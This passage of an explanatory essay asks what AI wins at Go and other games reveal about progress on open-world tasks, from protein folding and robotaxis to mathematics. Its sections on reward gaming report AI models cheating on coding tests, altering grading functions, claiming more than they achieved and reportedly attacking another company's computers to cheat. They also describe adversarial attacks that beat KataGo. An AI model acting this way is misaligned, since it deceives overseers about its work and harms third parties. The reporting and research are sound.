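The most famous system that people link to AlphaGo is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In the March 2026 retrospective, Hassabis presents protein folding as the first scientific problem that DeepMind took on after Go showed that its programs could handle a huge number of possibilities. The biochemist James Rothman made the same connection in the title of *Starting at Go* (2023), where he called the achievement extraordinary but stressed that it rested on decades of laboratory work on protein structures.

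AlphaFold 2 works quite differently from AlphaGo. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a 2025 review of research on smell and taste receptors, describes two linked networks. One works out which parts of the protein are close together and how they have evolved, and the other builds the shape. AlphaFold 2 then feeds its answer back in three times to refine it. In the 2020 round of the main competition for predicting protein structures, it scored 244.0 by one measure, and the runner-up scored 92.1.

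The program uses no tree search, because it refines a single answer and never chooses between lines of play. It doesn't use self-play either. Its network learned from known protein structures, mostly from a public archive called the Protein Data Bank (*Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of drug discovery). If anything, this resembles the first stage of AlphaGo's training, in which the policy network learned from 30 million positions from human games. AlphaGo Zero dropped that stage.

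Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that games are useful for research because they are "a microcosm of something important in real life" that people can practice many times. A program can't practice protein folding this way. It can guess a protein's shape in seconds, but checking the guess takes laboratory work, so DeepMind relied on results that laboratories had already produced.

Some of the people behind AlphaGo also worked on AlphaFold. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) lists as authors both Hassabis and David Silver, who was a lead author on the AlphaGo papers. AlphaGo's success may also have given DeepMind the confidence to attempt proteins, which is roughly what Hassabis claims. If so, AlphaFold owes something to the laboratory's work on AlphaGo, though it uses little of AlphaGo's method.

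### From Atari to chatbots

Another technique went from games into products that hundreds of millions of people use, and it draws little on AlphaGo. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system when nobody can write down a scoring rule. They tested it on Atari games and simulated robots.

A person watched pairs of short video clips of the system's behavior and picked the better clip in each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a number that agreed with the person's choices. If two clips have rewards *r₁* and *r₂*, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

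*e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)*

If two clips have predicted rewards of 2 and 1, for example, the probability that a person prefers the first is 73%. The same kind of formula turns two players' Elo ratings into a chance of winning, so each choice between clips is treated like the result of a match. The system then trained by reinforcement learning to earn more of the predicted reward. People judged less than 1% of its behavior. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a scoring rule for it.

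Atari games were a good test of this because they have a score. The researchers could hide the score from the system during training, then use it to measure how well human judgments had replaced it.

OpenAI later applied the procedure to language models. People compared written answers instead of video clips, a reward model learned their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to write answers that the reward model rated highly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022, then ChatGPT, and the technique became standard in chatbot training. The researchers had tested the procedure on games, but OpenAI did not reuse the trained Atari players. Applying the procedure to language required new human judgments and a language model that had already learned from a vast amount of text.

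### What carried over

Hassabis traces several systems back to AlphaGo, and AlphaProof is the strongest example. He also says that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that a version of Gemini reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", though the retrospective does not describe that approach. Other examples are closer to analogies. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and improves computer code, explores possible programs "just as AlphaGo searched for the best move". DeepMind's AI co-scientist has several agents debate hypotheses, and Hassabis traces its search and reasoning to AlphaGo too. Similarities this broad would link AlphaGo to almost any system that considers alternatives before answering.

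Hassabis expects AGI to need a combination of Gemini's understanding of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialized tools such as AlphaFold. He calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and doesn't claim that the game programs were general. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which commentators first took for a mistake and which later decided the game. But Hassabis thinks real invention would mean coming up with a game as deep as Go, which AlphaGo did not do.

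The trained programs did not transfer to other tasks. Even with AlphaZero, DeepMind trained a separate copy for each of the three games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *AlphaZero* that AI systems which master a skill often fail on "even slightly modified tasks". They saw AlphaZero as a step toward solving this problem because one algorithm had learned three games. They had shown that the algorithm was flexible, but each program it produced was as narrow as Deep Blue.

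Making the algorithm useful outside games took people a lot of work. More than six years passed between the AlphaZero preprint and AlphaProof's Olympiad result. In that time, DeepMind had to choose a formal language, build a supply of a million problems and replace AlphaZero's randomly initialized network with a language model already trained on human writing. AlphaGo Zero had become famous for learning without human examples, because they had held the earlier Go program back. DeepMind found them useful again in mathematics.

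## The objection that games have fixed and fully known rules

AlphaProof and AlphaDev succeeded on problems that a computer could simulate as exactly as a board game. Critics of the argument from games think few important problems are like that. They believe game-playing systems win because games are closed worlds, in which all possible states, moves and outcomes are fixed in advance, and that the same methods will fail in open settings.

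The objection depends on three claims about games:

1. The rules cover every state and move, so a program never faces a situation outside them.
2. A computer can simulate the game exactly and cheaply, so a program can play millions of practice games and lose them at no cost.
3. The test resembles the practice, because a championship match has the same rules as the training games.

Critics add that most work meets none of these conditions. A building site manager may find that a supplier has gone bankrupt or that the foundations have flooded. No rulebook lists everything that could happen next, and no program can play the project through a million times. The next site will have different ground and suppliers. If the critics are right, a win at Go is good evidence that AI can master other tasks with fixed and known rules, but weak evidence that it can manage a building site.

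Psychologists drew a similar line when they studied human experts. Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing or biased, as Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains. His example of someone in a kind environment was a meteorologist, who soon finds out whether a forecast was right. In an abstract quoted in Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), he and two colleagues later described an environment as kind when the setting where people learn closely matches the setting where they use what they learned.

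In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle their differences over expert intuition. Kahneman had mostly studied its errors and Klein its successes. They agreed that the value of an expert's hunch depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

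Board games are the standard example of a kind environment, but kind environments can still be very difficult, and some paid work takes place in them. *Kind and Wicked* (2024) counts programming as an example, because a compiler reports many errors immediately. The claim that most work meets none of the three conditions is therefore too strong for programming and mathematics, though it fits construction well.

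### What simulation buys

The video game Dota 2 shows how much of a program's success can come from a game being easy to simulate. In it, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one character. The game is much messier than Go, because a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units, a match takes about 20,000 decisions, and the rules run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five nevertheless learned to beat the world champions without using any human games. It played 80% of its practice games against its current self and the rest against older versions.

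OpenAI could train OpenAI Five just by running the game many times at once, without explaining the rules. OpenAI (2019) estimated that the system practiced for about 45,000 years of game time over ten months. A person who played ten hours a day for ten years would accumulate about four years of game time.

The team also simplified the game. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and the team removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts chose which items to buy and in what order heroes gained abilities. There are about 5 million ways to fill the two teams from 17 heroes without repeats, and about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways from 117.

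It's unclear how much the small hero pool mattered. Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but that result covers only the early part of training. When OpenAI trained the system on up to 25 heroes for several weeks, it played the new ones at roughly the 95th percentile of players and did not reach professional standard before the championship match.

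OpenAI Five could cope with some changes to the rules. Dota's publisher updates the game regularly, and one update came eight days before the match against the champions. The team adapted the trained network to each new version and continued training. Including adaptations for its own changes to the system, it did this more than twenty times in ten months. This flexibility was real, but it depended on the team being able to simulate each new version immediately.

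After the match, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five to look for weaknesses. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods could solve any two-team contest of this type that "can be simulated in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances". OpenAI noted that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

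DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II without needing a simplified version. In this strategy game, players build an economy and an army in real time, again without seeing the whole map. Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies in such games, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who learns to beat rock with paper then loses to scissors. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) instead trained a league of agents, which began by imitating human games. Some of the agents practiced against particular groups of other agents, so the league kept producing new strategies and counter-strategies.

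AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank in StarCraft II, with all three of the game's races. According to DeepMind (2019), it played on the official server with the same maps and conditions as people. Reinforcement learning therefore succeeded despite the game's complexity and hidden information, which weakens the part of the objection about tidy rules. AlphaStar still depended on a game that a computer could run as often as the researchers liked.

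### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

The third claim, that the test resembles the practice, can be false even within a game. KataGo, an open-source Go program, trains much as AlphaZero did and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. Because the adversary would have learned little from losing every game, the team started with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved. They then gradually increased the strongest version's search.

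The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it.

The second adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations for each move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations a move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so its confidence was a poor guide to the result, as Kahneman and Klein warn confidence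 can be in people.

The adversary loses to human amateurs but almost always beats KataGo. No single rating can describe such a program, because under the Elo formula a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent should win only about one game in 100,000. People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

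KataGo missed this despite playing so many practice games because self-play trained it on the positions that come up when it plays itself. Strong human opponents produce a similar enough mix of positions, but games against the adversary are full of large rings that self-play gave KataGo no reason to build. The rules allow these positions, so Go is still a closed world. But even Go can be "wicked" in Hogarth's later terms, because the setting where KataGo learned does not match the one where it played the adversary.

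KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. That defeated the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

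| Defense | KataGo-style program's simulations per move | Best new adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, later version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped. After the arms race, for example, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. But Tseng and colleagues could still train an adversary that often beat each defense, usually with a variation on the ring. The variations look almost the same to a person, and a few words are enough to teach a novice to avoid them. KataGo learned to defend against the rings it had practiced on but did not learn the general idea.

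The vision transformer experiment tested a suggestion by KataGo's developer that the network judged whether a group was safe by looking at small areas, a method that would fail for a large ring. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program may explore little when its opponent has identical habits.

Minimax has mastered tic-tac-toe in the strict sense that no opponent can ever beat it, but KataGo has mastered Go only in the sense that it beats opponents whose play is roughly what its training prepared it for. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol and the milestone wins by OpenAI Five and AlphaStar also showed this weaker kind of mastery. Tseng and colleagues argue that if programs can't be made reliable in Go, making them reliable in open-ended uses will probably be harder.

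However, Wang and colleagues had to train against a frozen opponent for a very long time to find KataGo's weakness, which ordinary players had missed in about three years of playing with it. The gap in its knowledge therefore did little harm in normal use. Such gaps matter more where someone has a reason to look for them, or where unusual situations arise on their own.

### Driving in an open world

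Unusual situations come up on roads all the time. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google, had aimed to drive on freeways since the project started in 2009, but it did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

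On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the company then paused customer freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

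Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled its cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Similarly, training KataGo on known failures left it vulnerable to variations on them. Construction crews aren't looking for weaknesses to exploit, though, so Waymo's cars only have to handle the situations that arise on roads.

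CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other situations the cars had handled badly, including flooded streets, stopped school buses, a power outage and the crowds at a fireworks show. According to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a television station that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". In a traffic break, for example, the road hasn't changed, but a driver has to work out what the police want.

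Yet Waymo also reports that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a figure that *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) cites alongside the ban. Waymo's freeway service began recently, so most of the miles behind that figure were probably on city streets, and it may not apply to freeways. But city streets are also an open world, with pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who break the rules. A strong version of the objection, that AI only works where someone has fixed the rules in advance, is therefore false.

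The two findings are compatible because injury crash rates reflect average performance over many miles. A car that is never drunk or distracted can have a good average and still handle a rare situation worse than almost any person would. Whether the average or the rare case matters more depends on the job, and here regulators gave the rare case more weight.

### Can simulators become more like the world?

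Researchers who still train AI in games respond differently, by making the simulated world more like the real one. MuZero had already learned its own model of a game. Simulating a much wider range of situations would relax the objection's second condition, and training one agent in many different worlds would relax the third.

DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) took the second approach. The team started with a version of the Gemini language model and trained it further on records of people playing video games. The resulting agent, SIMA 2, sees only the screen and acts only through the keyboard and mouse, as a person does, so it gets no list of legal moves and no description of the game's internal state. The team trained it on seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*, and three research environments. It takes instructions from the player, and can plan several steps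 toward a goal and talk about what it is doing.

The team then tested SIMA 2 on two games it had not been trained to play. One was *ASKA*, a Viking survival game recent enough that Gemini's training data probably contained little about it. The other was *Minecraft*, with 50 tasks that each started from 15 different situations. Gemini's training data surely contained a great deal about *Minecraft*, so that test partly measured whether SIMA 2 could apply written information in play. The team reports that the agent carried skills over to new games and came much closer to human performance than its predecessor.

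This is better evidence of breadth than OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, neither of which could play another game. But *ASKA* has a lot in common with the training games, including gathering resources, building and combat. SIMA 2's breadth also came largely from starting with a model that had learned about the open world from text and images, then adding human play. This was an improvement on earlier agents that learned from scratch, which rarely worked outside the settings they had trained in.

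DeepMind's Genie 3 generates virtual worlds from written descriptions. A user can move through them in real time, and they stay consistent for a few minutes (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). Users can also change the weather or add an object partway through, which would let an agent practice "what if" situations. The SIMA Team placed SIMA 2 in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, where Gemini models set tasks and judged the results, and reports that the agent learned new skills there without human demonstrations. However, the team assessed how well SIMA 2 coped with these worlds only by observation and gave no scores, so the demonstration is suggestive at best.

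The generated worlds are still far less dependable than a game engine. Genie 4, which followed in October 2026, can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, while a Dota 2 match lasts about 45 minutes. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* reports that objects can drift or change, that several independent agents are hard to simulate together, and that the model does not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. These are serious faults in a simulator meant to train self-driving cars to handle roadworks.

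A simulation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. OpenAI trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation to turn a block, using the training system it had built for Dota 2, and the skill carried over to a physical robot. The usual method is to vary the simulation widely, so that reality looks like one more variation. Berner and colleagues similarly randomized the heroes' starting strength and gold in Dota 2. Varying the simulation works when the designers know roughly what might vary, as they do for the weight of a block.

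Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a learned driving simulator, according to Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, which relied on Wikipedia for this. The freeway incidents came nine months later. They don't prove that the simulator was useless, since it may have prevented others. But even in a very good simulator, a car can practice handling a police traffic break only if someone thinks to request one or the simulator generates one unprompted.

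## The objection that games have clear rewards

Even perfect simulators would not remove this objection. A simulator can work out the result of an action, but reinforcement learning also needs a number for how good that result is, which games provide. Users of a perfect simulation of a school would still have to decide which of two simulated classes had turned out better, and teachers, parents and employers would disagree.

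A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute reliably, such as a win, a passed test or a checked proof. The AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025). Go has nearly all of them:

- Everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, because the rules settle who won.
- Checking a result takes a moment.
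- Many checks can run at once. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million practice games in three days gave it about 19 results a second.
- The check follows quality closely. Winning is the whole aim of Go, so a program can't win and still have missed the point.
- Results come in degrees. One game gives only a win or a loss, but the average over many games can separate a program that wins 52% of the time from one that wins 55%.

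### Where training stalls without a score

Suppose developers want to use the method DeepMind used to train AlphaZero to train a system that advises patients. A 55-year-old man has high blood pressure, and the system can recommend starting a drug now or trying a change of diet first. It recommends the drug, much as a Go program picks a move.

Training now needs a result. The most important one is whether the man has a stroke, which may take ten years to find out. Wei's own example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to test.

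If the developers wait and the man stays healthy, the procedure rewards the advice, but he would probably have stayed healthy anyway. If the drug lowers the ten-year risk of a stroke from 5% to 4%, it changes the outcome for about one patient in a hundred. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to detect that difference, and it would settle only one choice between two pieces of advice. A Go program makes a couple of hundred choices in every game and plays millions of games.

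Learning by trial and error also requires making mistakes. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, and its losses harmed no one, but no hospital would let a system start by giving patients random advice.

Even with unlimited patients and time, the developers would have to decide what to count. The drug may make the man tired, and some people would accept a higher risk of stroke to avoid that. A program can combine strokes and tiredness into one score only after someone has decided how much tiredness one stroke is worth, and patients disagree about that.

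Running a school raises the same difficulties. Schools get exam results as numbers every year, but a system rewarded for raising the average could do so by keeping weak pupils out of the exam.

When a task has no score, developers usually ask people to rate the system's output, as OpenAI did when it trained ChatGPT on human preferences. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, describe the drawback in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). An expert who rates a health assistant's advice judges it before anyone has seen its consequences, so the system can't discover a strategy that is better than the expert realizes. If Lee Sedol's colleagues had scored AlphaGo's moves one at a time, they might have marked Move 37 as a mistake.

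### Reward gaming

Reward gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. A school does this when it keeps weak pupils out of the exam. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) showed that it can happen even in a game, a boat race called *CoastRunners*.

People who play *CoastRunners* try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Researchers trained a system to raise its score, assuming that the score would reflect racing ability. The system found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

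To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a boat that completes the course hits 30 targets in two minutes, while a boat circling in the lagoon hits three every ten seconds. After two minutes, the circling boat has hit 36.

Designers add points along the route because a learner rewarded only at the finish has little to learn from. Such sparse rewards are why MuZero scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge*. DeepMind (2020) explained that extra rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the bonus for each step equals the change in some measure of progress, such as distance covered along the course. A boat that circles back to where it started then gains nothing, because it loses on the way back whatever it earned on the way out.

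That repair works when designers can write down a measure of progress, which they mostly can't do for a patient or a school. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper, also gives a general result. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy score can never lower the true one. It proves that, across all possible ways of behaving, including randomized ones, a proxy that differs from the true goal can be unhackable only if one of the two scores never varies. The theorem shows that a harmful shortcut exists, but not that training will find it. If the system can choose only from a limited set of behaviors, useful unhackable proxies do exist.

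Language models now find many of these shortcuts when they write code. Developers often reward a model when its program passes a set of automated tests. Suppose an honest attempt passes six of ten tests, and another passes all ten by looking up the expected answers. Training makes the second kind of attempt more likely, and the next model starts with the habit.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026) collects examples of models cheating on their tasks. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about risks from advanced AI. In a 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR, models cheated in 80% of runs under the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI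 models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them.

Rogero reports a case from OpenAI that involved no tests. To give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality, OpenAI trained a reward model, which happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT learned to mention these creatures, and so did later models, because OpenAI used ChatGPT's answers to train them.

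In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often current AI models cheated when acting as agents in 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

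TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants cheating rates very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day. If each chance were independent and as tempting as those in the tests, an agent with a 0.8% cheating rate would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once in a hundred chances. At a 4.1% rate, the probability would be 98%.

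It's unclear whether better models cheat more. CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found no relation between cheating and capability, and that the institute's researchers attributed the differences to training methods. Rogero's survey found studies with conflicting results. The gap between cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8% among models of the same season suggests that developers have a good deal of control over cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the grading function. Thaman also linked more reinforcement learning to more cheating, as one would expect if models learn to cheat from imperfect rewards.

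### A stronger form of the objection

Wei turned the observation about clear rewards into a prediction he calls verifier's law. He proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

The law depends on an asymmetry between solving and checking. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check, but checking every claim in a fact-heavy essay may take longer than writing it. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Someone who writes an answer key for a math contest, or thorough tests for a programming problem, can then check thousands of attempts with little extra effort.

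This is a better objection than the bare statement that games have clear rewards and life doesn't, because it allows for degrees and implies where progress should come first. But the word "solvable" lets a defender explain any failure on an easily checked problem by saying that no solution was within reach, so only the claim about which tasks come first can really be tested. Wei's main evidence, that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, is also weak. As he notes, a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular, so there are few such benchmarks to compare with, and AI might have done well on those too.

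Silver and Sutton accept this objection but expect that it can be overcome. They write that the systems that mastered Go, StarCraft and Dota "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. They propose taking rewards from measurements of the world instead of expert opinion. If a user asks for help getting fit, the system could compute a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. If a user wants to learn Spanish, it could use exam results. The user would occasionally report whether the help was working, and the system would adjust the mix of measurements.

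Such rewards would remove the ceiling that expert raters impose, since the system could learn that unpopular advice works. But outcomes such as strokes would still take just as long to occur, and the system could game the rewards. Beta blockers, which are common heart drugs, lower a person's resting heart rate without improving fitness, so a system rewarded for a low heart rate could score well by recommending them. Silver and Sutton rely on the user's feedback to catch such problems, which works only if the user notices them.

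In *The Second Half* (Yao, 2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked why the economy had barely changed even though AI had beaten the world champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on law exams. He thought reinforcement learning had finally become general, because one recipe built on language models now worked for software, contest mathematics and operating a computer with a mouse. He therefore did not blame the training methods for the lack of economic change.

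Yao blamed the tests for AI's slow economic effects. A typical test has an agent work alone from start to finish and scores each task separately, as if it were a game. Employees ask questions as they work, and their tasks often depend on earlier ones. If he is right, researchers can now build AI that wins almost any contest they can define, and the hard part is defining contests in which winning is useful. He therefore expected evaluation to matter more than training from then on. The slow economic effects also have other causes, such as the time companies take to adopt new tools.

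### The prediction in 2026

Mathematics fits Wei's prediction best. In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), listed "unclear rewards", long-term planning and a lack of training data among the obstacles to AI doing high-quality mathematical research on its own. He thought some of these might be overcome soon.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* also reports a dispute over credit with the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on related equations. On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime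 numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, count both among the results that will make people remember 2026 as the year mathematics changed.

Computers checked both proofs. The one for the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No person could read that much in a day, but Lean checks every step, so people only have to confirm that the short formal statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis.

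Cheating is also much harder in Lean than on a set of software tests. Tests check only the cases that someone thought of, and the programmer Keles doubts that any two people would write the same tests for the same system. A model can pass the tests with a program that fails in every other case, whereas a Lean proof has to hold for every case covered by the statement it proves.

Another example is the rebuilding of video games' source code. Companies sell games as machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from source code that people can read. Hobbyists rebuild lost or secret source code by writing new code, compiling it and comparing the output with the original game. This used to take teams of volunteers years. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI for it, and one of their main sites, decomp.dev, closed that month, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering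 Community Shuts Down*. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026), the work suits AI agents because a program can automatically check the result against the original. An agent can also match one function at a time and see how much is left.

These successes don't prove that checkable rewards caused them. Companies also choose mathematics because it makes headlines. Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Harris of Columbia University told AFP the main laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment. If companies put more people and computing power into mathematics than into nursing, mathematics would advance faster even if both were equally easy to check.

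Easy checking also doesn't guarantee that AI will succeed. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* reports that in May 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though proofs of the other 344 would have been just as easy to check.

### Progress without a checkable score

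Language models have also improved at work that no program can grade. OpenAI tested its models and others on tasks from 44 occupations, including documents and plans of the kind professionals produce. Experienced people in each field compared the results with a human expert's work without knowing which was which. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the 2016 piece about the boat race, wrote in *Import AI 429* (Clark, 2025) that the models were already extremely close to the human standard and that he expected them to pass it soon. Yao lists creative writing and long answers to open questions, which also have no answer key, among the tasks his single recipe covers.

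Part of the explanation is that language models first learn from a checkable score on a different task, predicting the next word. The text supplies the right answer at once, billions of times over. Much of what a model needs to predict the next word of a medical textbook also helps it advise a patient. Silver and Sutton credit this kind of training with a breadth that game-playing systems never had. Human ratings then improve the models further.

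So AI can improve without a verifiable reward, but there is still evidence that it improves faster with one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that agents were significantly weaker on tasks that are hard to "hill-climb", meaning tasks where one can't make a small change, see whether a score went up and repeat. On those tasks, the agents made critical errors, found reasons to do an easier version of the task and claimed more than they had achieved. Clark's occupations don't settle the matter, because the experts rated reports before the outcomes were known, and a report that an expert likes on first reading may still turn out to be wrong.

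### A proxy for understanding

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published an objection called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. They feared that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. One of them was Terence Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026).

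Their complaint resembles the story of the boat, except that here the machine did exactly what everyone had asked. For centuries, anyone who proved a hard theorem almost always understood something new along the way, so mathematicians could reward the proof and get the understanding with it. Thousands of agents can produce a proof that no one understands, much as Deep Blue won without general intelligence.

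In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that proofs such as the classification of finite simple groups are too long for any one person to absorb. He compared the change to GPS, which made the once-prized skill of finding longitude unnecessary. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agreed that understanding is the point but noted that universities have long hired and promoted people by counting papers. He found it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at it.

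Doğan's point is fair, but it strengthens the medalists' warning about proxies. Universities counted papers and OpenAI counted targets because understanding is hard to measure. Nguyen may be right that other people will work out what the new proofs mean. Brune and van Erven expect that to become the main work of mathematics, now that proofs are plentiful. What matters for forecasting is that AI first reached the part of mathematics with a clear score, while no existing program can check whether a mathematician has understood something.

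### What a win at Go could have foretold

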